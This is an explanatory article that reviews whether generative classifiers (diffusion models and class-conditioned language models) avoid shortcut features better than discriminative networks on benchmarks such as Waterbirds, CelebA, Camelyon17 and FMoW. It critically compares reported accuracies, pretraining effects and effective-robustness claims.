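# Generative classifiers on spurious-correlation and subpopulation-shift benchmarks

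## Shortcuts, benchmarks and the two kinds of classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an online comment, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers usually train it on labelled examples and test it on new examples from the same source. High accuracy on such a test is weak evidence of accuracy on data from elsewhere, because the model may rely on a feature that happens to accompany the label in the training data. Researchers call this a shortcut, or a spurious feature, and have built benchmarks that expose it. Most proposed remedies keep the ordinary kind of classifier, which predicts the label directly from the input, and change its training data or objective. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, proposed a different kind, which trains a generative model on the inputs of each class and gives a new input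 the label under which the model finds it most probable. They reported gains on five benchmarks. Work on text and on an older family of generative models has suggested the opposite.

### Waterbirds and its vocabulary

The usual teaching example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs from one collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Species such as gulls, pelicans and mallards are labeled waterbirds, and all others are labeled landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

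Here the bird is the core feature, the part of the input that defines the label and still predicts it after the data change. The background is the spurious feature. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds but only 5% of landbirds appear on a water background, so the background helps predict the label. Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, so the background carries no information about the label there.

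Each combination of a label and a value of the spurious feature defines a group, and Waterbirds has four. The background matches the bird type in the two majority groups, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, but not in the two minority groups. A classifier that took the shortcut of using only the background would be right on 95% of the training images and wrong on every minority image.

Average accuracy hides this failure, so the standard score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary method of minimising the average loss over the training set. The network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. It also fitted the training images of every group perfectly, including the 56 rare ones. In effect, it memorised those exceptions without learning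 a rule that held for new images of the same kind.

Worst-group accuracy varies widely with training settings that barely change average accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%; a strong penalty on large weights gave 95.7% and 21.3%. This is partly because the test set is artificially balanced, so they compute the average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, and landbirds on land alone make up 73% of that data. Worst-group figures for ordinary classifiers are therefore hard to interpret without the training settings.

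Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put the problem into a formula. They treat an input x as a core part together with an attribute a, such as the background, and use Bayes' rule to split the probability of the label y into three factors:

p(y|x) = [p(core|y) / p(core)] × [p(a|y, core) / p(a|core)] × p(y)

They assume that the first factor stays the same after a shift. The second changes when the shortcut no longer predicts the class. The third, p(y), is the class prior, the probability of each class before the input is seen, and it sets the decision threshold. Yang and colleagues use the formula to sort datasets by what is skewed in them. By their criteria, Waterbirds and CelebA contain a spurious correlation. Papers often describe CivilComments in the same terms, but Yang and colleagues find that its spurious correlation is too weak to count, and that its skew is in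 how common the different attributes and classes are.

### Subpopulation shift and domain shift

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, supplies the definitions that most later work follows. It models the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, years or demographic groups, whose proportions differ between training and test data.

In a subpopulation shift, every domain in the test data also occurs in training, but the proportions differ or rare domains count for more in the score. The usual score is accuracy in the worst domain. In a domain shift, which Koh and colleagues call domain generalisation, the test domains do not occur in training, and the usual score is average accuracy on the new domain. Under subpopulation shift, the training set holds at least a few examples that contradict the shortcut, which a good learner could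 use. There may be no such examples under domain shift, so the learner has to rely on whatever stayed constant across the training domains.

### The five benchmarks

Li and colleagues ran their comparison on five datasets, and most of the later evidence refers back to them.

| Benchmark | Task | Training examples | What shifts | Score | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird (2 classes) | 4,795 images | Subpopulation: background | Worst-group accuracy | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
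| CelebA | Blond hair or not (2 classes) | 162,770 images | Subpopulation: gender | Worst-group accuracy | 1,387 (blond men) |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or normal tissue (2 classes) | 302,436 image patches | Domain: a new hospital | Accuracy at the new hospital | No groups |
| FMoW | Land use from satellite images (62 classes) | 76,863 images | Domain (later years) and subpopulation (regions) | Accuracy in the worst region | Oceania has the fewest images |
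| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not (2 classes) | 269,038 comments | Subpopulation: identity mentions | Worst-group accuracy | About 1,000 (see below) |

CelebA is a dataset of celebrity portraits in which the spurious correlation occurs naturally. Blond men make up under 1% of the training set, so "male" becomes a cue for "not blond". The standard network of Sagawa and colleagues had an accuracy of 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group.

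The inputs in Camelyon17 are 96-by-96-pixel patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, taken from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) gives the split as three hospitals for training, a fourth with 34,904 patches for validation, and a fifth with 85,054 for testing. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that identifies differences in staining as the main source of variation between hospitals' slides. The patches have no stain labels, so researchers cannot sort them into groups that fit or contradict a shortcut.

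FMoW (Functional Map of the World) combines both kinds of shift. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, and the score is the accuracy in the worst of five world regions. The baseline network of Koh and colleagues scored 58.3% in its worst region on images from the training years and 32.3% on later ones, where the worst region was Africa. Oceania had the fewest training images but the highest accuracy, 59.1%, so scarcity alone does not explain the gap. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa's mix of land uses differs from the rest of the world's, with fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes. To test whether the later images are just harder to classify, they included some in a training set of the same size. Worst-region accuracy rose to 48.6%, which suggests that the shift itself caused much of the drop.

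CivilComments is a dataset of comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment, and a majority vote decided whether it was labeled toxic. The annotations also record which of eight identities a comment mentions (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black, White). Pairing each identity with each label gives 16 groups. These overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and many comments belong to no group because they mention none.

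The smallest group, toxic comments that mention other religions, has 520 of the 133,782 test comments. Koh and colleagues say the training data follow similar proportions, which would mean about 1,050 such training comments. Yang and colleagues count 1,003 in the smallest group, but in a training set of 148,304 comments.

With so many groups, the worst one can differ from model to model. Koh and colleagues' ERM baseline reached only 57.4% accuracy on toxic comments that mention other religions, so it missed many of them. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a classifier whose lowest group is non-toxic comments that mention Black people, at 44.0%, so it raised many false alarms. Moving the decision threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other. On Waterbirds, the classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* shows the familiar pattern of high accuracy for landbirds on land (97.3%) and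 low accuracy for waterbirds on land (56.5%).

### Predicting the label or modelling the input

A discriminative classifier is a model trained to predict the label from the input directly, that is, to learn p(y|x). Almost every image classifier of the past decade belongs to this kind. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of an input given its class, and reaches the label through Bayes' rule:

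p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The denominator is the same for every class, so the classifier can ignore it and pick the class with the largest p(x|y) p(y). Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936 worked this way, as did the naive Bayes classifiers of early machine learning. The approach fell out of use because nobody could model data as complicated as photographs well enough.

Bayes' rule does not by itself protect a generative classifier from shortcuts. If both kinds of classifier captured the training distribution perfectly, they would give identical answers, and both would treat a water background as 19-to-1 evidence for a waterbird. A model that uses this shortcut can still classify a bird correctly against a misleading background if it has learned the core feature sharply, but not if it has learned it poorly. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a particular bird's appearance is 1,000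 times as probable among waterbirds as among landbirds. If the bird is on land, and appearance and background are independent within each class, the 19-to-1 evidence for landbird reduces the evidence for waterbird from 1,000 to 1 to about 53 to 1.

The argument for generative classifiers is therefore about what networks learn from finite data. Li and colleagues (2025) reason that a discriminative network can fit the majority groups from the background alone, after which the loss on those images is close to zero and provides little signal for learning about birds. A generative model has to account for the whole image, feathers as well as waves, so its training signal does not vanish in the same way. They also hypothesize that a generative model will give more weight to the feature that agrees with the label more consistently. The drawback is that the generative objective also rewards modelling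 everything unrelated to the label, such as the texture of the leaves, and a model with limited data or capacity may learn those details instead of the relevant ones.

### Scoring an image with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. During training, a procedure adds random noise to an image at one of 1,000 strengths, and a network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image. In a class-conditional model the network also receives the class label. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, showed how to turn such a generator into a classifier without further training. Write x for the image, ε for the noise, xₜ for the image after noise of strength t, and f for the network. Then

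log p(x|y) ≈ −(average over t and ε of ‖ε − f(xₜ, y)‖²) + constant

The log-probability of the image under a class is roughly minus the average squared error in predicting the noise, so a smaller error means a more probable image. The corresponding equation in the 2025 paper omits the minus sign, although the text beside it correctly describes choosing the class with the lowest error.

A diffusion model cannot compute p(x|y) exactly, so Li and colleagues (2023) approximate it, starting from a lower bound on its logarithm. They drop one small term and weight all noise strengths equally, although the bound weights them unequally. They found that departing from the uniform weighting used in training hurt accuracy. The resulting score ranks classes well, but there is less reason to trust it as a calibrated probability.

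The procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw a noise strength t and a random noise pattern ε, and mix the noise into the image.
2. For each class in turn, let the network predict the noise given that class label, and record the squared error.
3. Repeat with many draws, using the same draws for every class.
4. Average the errors for each class and choose the class with the lowest average (given equal class priors).

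Here is a two-class case with four draws. All the numbers are invented.

| Draw | Error given "waterbird" | Error given "landbird" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 812 | 815 | 3 |
| 2 | 1,540 | 1,546 | 6 |
| 3 | 365 | 366 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,123 | 1,129 | 6 |
| Average | 960 | 964 | 4 |

The image's log-likelihood is 4 higher under "waterbird" than under "landbird", so the image is about 55 times as probable under "waterbird" (e⁴ ≈ 54.6). If the two classes are equally likely beforehand, the probability of waterbird is about 98%. A prior that favoured landbirds three to one would reduce the odds of waterbird to about 18 to 1.

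The table also shows why every class needs the same draws. Errors vary by more than a thousand from draw to draw, while the gap between classes is only a few units. If the classifier had scored "waterbird" on draws 2 and 4 and "landbird" on draws 1 and 3, landbird would have won by a large margin that came from the draws and not the classes. Li and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees dog. The error varied widely between noise patterns, but the difference between the prompts "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" stayed fairly steady. They also found that intermediate noise strengths separate classes best when only one strength is used, but that spreading the draws evenly over all strengths works better.

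### Scoring a text with a language model

For text, Li and colleagues (2025) use an autoregressive language model, which predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. They train it from scratch with one change. Where a sequence would normally begin with a generic start marker, they put a special token for the class. The model thus learns how toxic comments run and how non-toxic comments run. To classify a comment, it reads the text once behind each class token, and the classifier adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens:

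log p(x|y) = log p(x₁|y) + log p(x₂|x₁, y) + … + log p(xₙ|x₁ … xₙ₋₁, y)

The class with the highest sum wins. Unlike the diffusion score, this is the model's exact log-probability and involves no random draws.

For the three-word comment "you are kind", again with invented numbers, the model gives the words probabilities of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.02 after the non-toxic token, and the logarithms sum to −7.82. After the toxic token the probabilities are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.001, and the sum is −9.72. The non-toxic score is higher by 1.90, a likelihood ratio of about 6.7. The first word favoured "toxic" three to one, the second was neutral, and the third favoured "non-toxic" twenty to one. Every word enters the sum, whether or not it bears on toxicity. In a comment of several hundred tokens, many small differences in how well the model fits each class can together outweigh the one word that matters.

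The position of the class token determines the kind of classifier. If the token comes after the text, the model learns to predict the text without a label and then to predict the label from the text, which is p(y|x). This model, called a pseudo-generative classifier, trains on a generative objective but classifies in a single pass, as a discriminative model does.

### What classification costs

A discriminative classifier runs its network once per input. The generative text classifier needs one pass per class, so two for CivilComments. The diffusion classifier needs far more. Li and colleagues (2025) used 100 noise draws per class on Waterbirds, CelebA and Camelyon17, which means 200 passes per image, or about 17 million for the Camelyon17 test set. On FMoW they used 100 draws for each of the 62 classes and then 400 more for the five leading candidates, which means about 8,200 passes per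 image if each of the five received the full 400.

In the 2023 paper, classifying one image by pet breed took 18 seconds on a single graphics card, even though the procedure discarded all but five breeds after 25 draws for each. Classifying one image from ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes, took about 1,000 seconds with Stable Diffusion, a large public image generator. According to the 2025 paper, inference currently takes an impractical amount of computation. For now, these classifiers are mainly useful as evidence about what generative training teaches a model.

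### Effective robustness

The results below include two accuracies for each model. In-distribution (ID) accuracy uses test data like the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy uses shifted data, and worst-group accuracy replaces it for benchmarks with groups. The two usually rise together, so a new method that scores higher on shifted data may just be a better classifier overall, with no special resistance to shift.

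Effective robustness, a measure from earlier work on ImageNet, separates the two cases. Train many ordinary classifiers of different sizes and settings, and plot each as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. Fit a line through the points. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy that the line predicts from the model's ID accuracy

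Suppose, with invented figures, that the line runs through 50% OOD accuracy at 90% ID and 58% at 94%, a rise of two OOD points per ID point. A model with 92% ID and 69% OOD accuracy is 15 points above the 54% that the line predicts. Another model, with 96% ID and 62% OOD, has higher ID and OOD accuracy than most of the ordinary classifiers. It lies exactly on the line, so its effective robustness is zero, though it may still be the better model to use.

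The measure depends on an accurate line fit. The fit is imprecise if the ordinary classifiers have similar ID accuracy or noisy OOD scores. If a generative classifier's ID accuracy is outside their range, its height above the line depends on extrapolation.

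## Waterbirds and CelebA: shortcuts known in advance

Each image in Waterbirds and CelebA is labeled with both its class and its shortcut, which is the background in Waterbirds and the celebrity's gender in CelebA. Researchers can use the shortcut labels to train a network to treat the groups equally, or to choose the version of a network that does best on the rarest group, and almost all published methods do at least one of these. Li and colleagues used the labels only to compute final worst-group accuracy. They argue that developers rarely know in advance which shift their model will face, so they ruled out training or tuning that depends on knowing it.

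### The protocol

Li and colleagues trained every classifier from scratch so that no type of classifier could win because of better pretraining data. Researchers normally start these benchmarks with a network pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs.

The discriminative classifiers were ResNets, a standard family of image networks, with 50, 101 or 152 layers. For each size, Li and colleagues tried four learning rates and four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 48 combinations in all. They also applied random crops and horizontal flips to the training images, as is usual for such networks.

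The generative classifier was a class-conditional diffusion model with 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million in a ResNet-50. A pretrained encoder first compresses each image from 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each to a 32 × 32 grid with four values per cell. The diffusion model, which was trained from scratch, learns to remove noise from that grid. Li and colleagues kept the default training settings for image generation, and training took about three days on one graphics card. The generative classifier therefore had far less tuning than the discriminative ones, but far more parameters and computation.

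Worst-group accuracy can depend heavily on the rule used to choose settings and a stopping point. Li and colleagues chose by class-balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, on in-distribution validation images. Blond people make up about 15% of CelebA images but count for half of this score. Yang and colleagues compared such rules with an ideal rule that always picks the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, choosing by ordinary average accuracy lost 18.6 points of worst-group accuracy, while choosing by class-balanced accuracy lost 4.4, the smallest loss of the six rules they list. The selection rule therefore probably reduced the CelebA baselines' worst-group accuracy only a little. Yang and colleagues do not list Waterbirds among the datasets for this test.

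Li and colleagues compared the diffusion classifier with four discriminative methods:

- ERM is ordinary training, with no correction for shortcuts.
- Learning from Failure trains two networks at once. It makes the first one biased on purpose and uses it to find the examples on which the second should concentrate.
- Just Train Twice first trains an ordinary network for several epochs, then takes the training examples with a high loss as likely members of minority groups. It trains a new network on a set in which those examples appear more often.
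- Class-balanced training, which Li and colleagues call RWY/DFR, draws equally many examples from each class.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. DFR keeps a trained network and retrains only its last layer, using held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. Assembling such data requires group labels, so Li and colleagues, working without them, balanced the classes instead. Their DFR row therefore does not show how the original method performs.

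### Worst-group and in-distribution accuracy

All figures are percentages, and Li and colleagues give one number per method, without a spread over repeated runs.

| Method | Waterbirds, ID | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, ID | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.8 | 32.2 | 92.4 | 50.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 86.4 | 28.9 | 90.8 | 34.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 88.1 | 32.9 | 91.9 | 42.1 |
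| Class-balanced (RWY/DFR) | 90.8 | 31.6 | 94.1 | 68.9 |
| Generative (diffusion) | 96.8 | 79.4 | 91.2 | 69.4 |

On Waterbirds, all the discriminative methods got about two thirds of the worst group wrong. Random guessing would get about half wrong, so these networks were relying on a misleading feature, presumably the background. On images with the same mix as the training set, the four baselines scored between 86.4% and 90.8%, below the 95% that a classifier using only the background would score. The generative classifier scored 96.8%, more than the background alone would give, and cut the error in the worst group from 67.8% under ERM to 20.6%.

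On CelebA, by contrast, the generative classifier beat ERM by 18.9 points in the worst group but beat class-balanced training by only 0.5, and class-balanced training was 2.9 points better in distribution. The 0.5-point lead is almost certainly noise. The CelebA test set has 19,962 images, according to Yang and colleagues. If blond men are as rare there as in the training set (1,387 of 162,770 images), it has about 170 images of them, and the lead amounts to about one photograph. With so few images, random sampling of the test set alone gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points.

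On Waterbirds, the generative classifier beat every baseline by at least 46 points on the worst group and also had the highest in-distribution accuracy. On CelebA, the class-balanced ResNet, the simplest remedy in the comparison, matched it on the worst group and beat it in distribution. Based on CelebA alone, a developer would choose the ResNet, which also needs only one network pass per image, while the diffusion classifier needs 200.

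Li and colleagues also examined what the diffusion model learned from CelebA. They saved the model at several points in training and used each version to generate a picture for the same class from the same starting noise, with a sampling method that adds no further randomness. Early pictures had obvious defects, although the model already reached 90% class-balanced accuracy. The last version generated a picture of a blond man. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had come to assign a higher probability to blond men, weakening the link between hair colour and gender. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single sequence of pictures, and the worst-group score measures the same thing more directly.

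The diffusion model's validation loss predicted its classification accuracy better than the visual quality of its generated images did. On CelebA, accuracy rose as the loss fell. On Waterbirds, the model began to overfit, and accuracy fell as the validation loss rose. Checkpoint choice therefore matters on this small dataset, but Li and colleagues could choose one using only in-distribution images.

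### What the scatter plots add

For each benchmark, Li and colleagues also plotted in-distribution accuracy against worst-group accuracy. The plots have one point for every discriminative training run, but the generative points are checkpoints from a single diffusion run, so their spread shows how accuracy changed during training, not how much it would vary between runs.

On Waterbirds, by their reading, the generative classifier lies on the same trend line as the discriminative ones but further along it, so it has no effective robustness there. On CelebA, the generative classifiers lie well above the line.

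The CelebA rows of the table allow a rough version of this calculation. The four discriminative methods fall close to a straight line, with worst-group accuracy rising about 10.8 points for each point of in-distribution accuracy. At the generative classifier's in-distribution accuracy of 91.2%, the line predicts a worst-group accuracy of about 37%. The generative classifier reached 69.4%, about 32 points higher. A line through four results, each from a different method, is a weak basis for prediction, but the gap is much larger than their scatter around it. Class-balanced training, which lies on the same line, reached nearly the same worst-group accuracy as the generative classifier, but with higher in-distribution accuracy.

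On CelebA, then, the generative classifier shows effective robustness but not practical superiority. Li and colleagues value its position above the line because a generative classifier that kept that height while reaching 94% in-distribution accuracy would be far ahead of every discriminative method in the comparison. They tested larger diffusion models on other benchmarks but not on CelebA, so nobody knows whether extra capacity would improve the model in this way.

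The same calculation fails on Waterbirds. Across the four discriminative rows, worst-group accuracy stays between 28.9% and 32.9% while in-distribution accuracy ranges from 86.4% to 90.8%, so a line through them is almost flat. Extended to the generative classifier's 96.8%, the line would predict a worst-group accuracy of about 36%, and the generative classifier would seem to have very large effective robustness. Li and colleagues place the generative classifier on the line using the full set of runs, which is a better basis than four rows. But their best tabulated baseline is six points below it in distribution, and a trend that is hard to see below 91% is a poor guide at 97%. Their claim therefore deserves less confidence than the raw gain of 47 points.

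### How pretrained classifiers score

An ERM score of 32.2% on Waterbirds is far below the scores usually reported, because published models almost always start from ImageNet weights. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) reported 60.0% worst-group accuracy for the standard network. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, measured 68.8% for a pretrained ResNet-50 with ordinary training. The table below compares such figures with those of Li and colleagues. The pretrained results in the table date from 2022 and 2023, before the generative comparison.

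| Classifier | Starting weights | Group labels used | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, Kirichenko and colleagues | Random | No | 6.9 | 39.8 |
| ERM, Li and colleagues | Random | No | 32.2 | 50.5 |
| Generative, Li and colleagues | Random | No | 79.4 | 69.4 |
| DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues | Random | Yes | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| ERM, Yang and colleagues | ImageNet | No | 69.1 | 57.6 |
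| ERM, Kirichenko and colleagues | ImageNet | No | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| DFR with balanced classes, Yang and colleagues | ImageNet | No | 89.0 | 73.7 |
| DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues | ImageNet | Yes | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| DFR on ConvNeXt, a newer network, Izmailov and colleagues | Pretrained | Yes | 97 | 92 |

By this standard, the generative classifier's 79.4% is slightly better than a pretrained ResNet-50 with ordinary training and well below the best results. Li and colleagues describe their classifiers as state of the art on these benchmarks. This is true among classifiers trained from scratch without group labels, the comparison they set up, but not among all classifiers tested on the benchmarks.

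Li and colleagues' ERM baseline is not unusually weak for a model trained from scratch, though. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a randomly initialised ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and got 6.9% worst-group accuracy. Its average accuracy was 88.0%, close to the 88.8% of Li and colleagues. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the low worst-group score to the dataset, whose 4,795 images are too few to learn useful visual features from scratch. The generative classifier reached 79.4% with the same images, 25.5 points above the 53.9% of from-scratch DFR, which used group labels. This is the most impressive comparison in the generative classifier's favour on either dataset. On CelebA, however, from-scratch DFR with group labels scored 85.0%, nearly 16 points above the generative classifier.

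An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues may explain the contrast. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with the usual 95% correlation. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on test images with the original backgrounds and 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. Retraining that layer on balanced data is therefore enough to recover most of the lost accuracy.

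On CelebA, a randomly initialised network trained on 162,770 images learned features of blond hair good enough for the retrained last layer to score 85.0%. On Waterbirds the retrained layer reached only 53.9%, which suggests that the network had learned poor bird features. Taken with the results of Li and colleagues, a plausible pattern is that the generative classifier was far ahead where discriminative networks had failed to learn the core feature. Where they had learned it but weighted it badly, balancing the classes worked as well. This pattern rests on two datasets and on experiments by different teams, so it is a hypothesis to test elsewhere.

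Pretraining matters so much on Waterbirds because ImageNet supplies most of what the task needs. Kirichenko and colleagues took an ImageNet network that had not been trained on Waterbirds, trained only a new last layer on group-balanced data, and reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 73.1% for the same procedure on CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found random initialisation uncompetitive on Waterbirds, but it trailed pretrained networks by much less on CelebA. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy kept rising as they pretrained on larger and more diverse datasets than ImageNet-1K.

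Pretraining also changes which shortcuts a network learns. *ModelDiff* (2022), which compares learning algorithms by the features they rely on, trained networks on Waterbirds both from scratch and from ImageNet weights. Adding a small yellow square to a test image raised the probability of "landbird" by 12% in the networks trained from scratch and lowered it in the pretrained ones. The pretrained networks instead treated human faces as a sign of landbirds. Waterbirds was built to contain one shortcut, the background, but a network with few training images can find others that the group labels do not track.

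The pretrained runs also help with the open question about the Waterbirds trend line, because they reach average accuracies that the from-scratch ResNets did not. Kirichenko and colleagues report average and worst-group accuracy for eight training configurations of a pretrained ResNet-50. Worst-group accuracy was 24.1% in the configuration with the lowest average accuracy, 94.4%. It was 66.4% at an average of 97.1%, and 71.5% and 74.9% in the two configurations at 98.1%. This steep rise fits Li and colleagues' interpretation that much of the generative classifier's gain accompanies better overall accuracy. The generative classifier's worst-group accuracy of 79.4%, at an average of 96.8%, is still about 13 points above that of the nearest pretrained configuration. However, the two teams may have averaged over groups differently, and in this range a one-point difference in average accuracy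 corresponds to a difference of more than ten points in worst-group accuracy.

Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice also do poorly in the pretrained results. Just Train Twice reached 81.1% on CelebA when its developers could tune it on validation images with group labels. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, where no method had such labels, it scored 48.3% and Learning from Failure scored 53.0%, both below ERM at 57.6%. Both methods also score below ERM on CelebA in Li and colleagues' results. These methods look for minority examples without group labels, but they need the labels to find settings at which the search works.

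Class balancing also had similar effects in both studies. Yang and colleagues reweighted the loss by class, which raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 69.6% on CelebA but only from 69.1% to 71.9% on Waterbirds. Their version of DFR reached 89.0% on Waterbirds without any group labels, probably because each bird type in the validation set appears equally often on land and on water. If DFR retrains the last layer on validation images, as in its original form, balancing the classes also balances the groups. DFR would then be using data from which someone had already removed the shortcut. Li and colleagues' class-balanced baseline, which got 31.6%, did not have such data.

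### Later work on the two datasets

Work on Waterbirds in 2026 still starts from pretrained models. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) applies a background-removing method to CLIP and SigLIP2, which were pretrained on images paired with text. It reports worst-group accuracy above 90% without labels for the minority groups, even when every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for all its experiments. Because these scores depend on outside data, they don't show how much a classifier can learn from the benchmark's own images, which is where the generative classifier did so well.

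As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of the generative result on Waterbirds or CelebA. *Generative vs Discriminative*, a later study of text classifiers, notes that most of the evidence that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts comes from vision. On Waterbirds and CelebA, that evidence comes from one team, which plotted one run of its diffusion classifier for each dataset.

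## New hospitals, years and image collections

Waterbirds and CelebA have shortcut labels, but Camelyon17, FMoW and the shifted versions of ImageNet do not. The test images come from another hospital in Camelyon17, from later years in FMoW and from a different collection in the ImageNet versions, and a developer cannot tell beforehand which features will stop predicting the class.

Li and colleagues (2025) evaluated methods on Camelyon17 and FMoW using the same protocol as for the two earlier datasets. All figures are percentages, again with one number per method.

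| Method | Camelyon17, ID | Camelyon17, new hospital | FMoW, ID | FMoW, worst region in later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.2 | 78.3 | 51.1 | 27.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 90.5 | 66.3 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 88.1 | 65.8 | 52.1 | 31.8 |
| Class-balanced (RWY/DFR) | 95.2 | 78.3 | 39.3 | 26.1 |
| Generative (diffusion) | 98.3 | 90.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |

The generative classifier has the best result in every column. On Camelyon17, it misclassified 9.2% of the patches from the new hospital, compared with 21.7% for ERM. On FMoW, it leads ERM by 8.3 points in the worst region but leads Just Train Twice by only 4.0. Class balancing changes nothing on Camelyon17, where tumour and normal patches are already equally common.

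### FMoW: a gain along the ordinary trend line

Li and colleagues group FMoW with Waterbirds. On both, the generative classifier does better than the discriminative models in and out of distribution, but it lies on their trend line, so it has no effective robustness.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared 162 models trained on FMoW and found a linear relationship between in-distribution accuracy and worst-region accuracy on later years (R² = 0.984). Networks pretrained on ImageNet fell on the same line, with higher accuracy on both measures. Changing the hyperparameters, the training time or the number of training images moved a model along the line but not off it.

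Miller and colleagues also offer a simple model of why such lines exist. Suppose the examples of two classes form round Gaussian clouds around two opposite centres. After the shift, the distance between the centres is α times as large, the spread of each cloud is γ times as large, and the centres have also moved in a random direction. For a linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction,

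Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations from the center of the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28). The approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows. With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy should reach about 81.5% after the shift, and one with 95% should reach about 87.5%. The linear relationship can fail if the clouds change shape, or if someone picks the shift with knowledge of the classifiers being tested.

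On FMoW, a discriminative network with 62.8% in-distribution accuracy would probably do about as well in the worst region as the diffusion model did. The diffusion model was unusual in reaching 62.8% with the same training images as the baselines, nearly 11 points above the best of them. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of less overfitting. Generative training had roughly the same effect as more labelled data would have had.

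Accuracy varies little between training runs on this dataset. Koh and colleagues report a worst-region accuracy of 31.9% for ERM tuned on in-distribution data, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points over three runs. A four-point lead over the best baseline is large by comparison. However, Koh and colleagues' ERM figure is 4.4 points higher than Li and colleagues', so the choice of network and training recipe changes accuracy by about as much as that lead.

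### Camelyon17: no line, and large differences between seeds

Li and colleagues claim effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments but only "potentially" on Camelyon17, because the results there are noisy. They measure it as height above a straight line fitted to their discriminative runs, which means little if the points do not lie near a line. Miller and colleagues had found no precise trend on Camelyon17. Among Miller and colleagues' networks with 95% in-distribution accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to about 95%. The range stayed wide after they averaged each model over ten training runs. ImageNet pretraining did not make the relation more precise, and strong data augmentation reduced the variation but did not remove it.

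On Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital depends heavily on the seed, the number that fixes a network's random starting weights and the order of its training examples. Koh and colleagues trained the same network with ten seeds, and its accuracy there averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. They describe the network as "wildly inconsistent" there and ask anyone who submits a result to train with ten seeds, compared with three for other datasets. When they tuned on in-distribution data, as Li and colleagues did, the average was 65.8% and the standard deviation 4.9 points.

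The generative classifier leads ERM by 12.5 points. If the diffusion model varied as much from seed to seed as those ERM networks, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6.9 points, and the lead would be 1.8 standard deviations. This is suggestive but not conclusive, and Li and colleagues did not measure how much the diffusion model varies. Their ERM baseline of 78.3% is also 12.5 points above the 65.8% average of Koh and colleagues, so the two teams' ERM results differ by as much as the generative classifier and ERM do in Li and colleagues' comparison.

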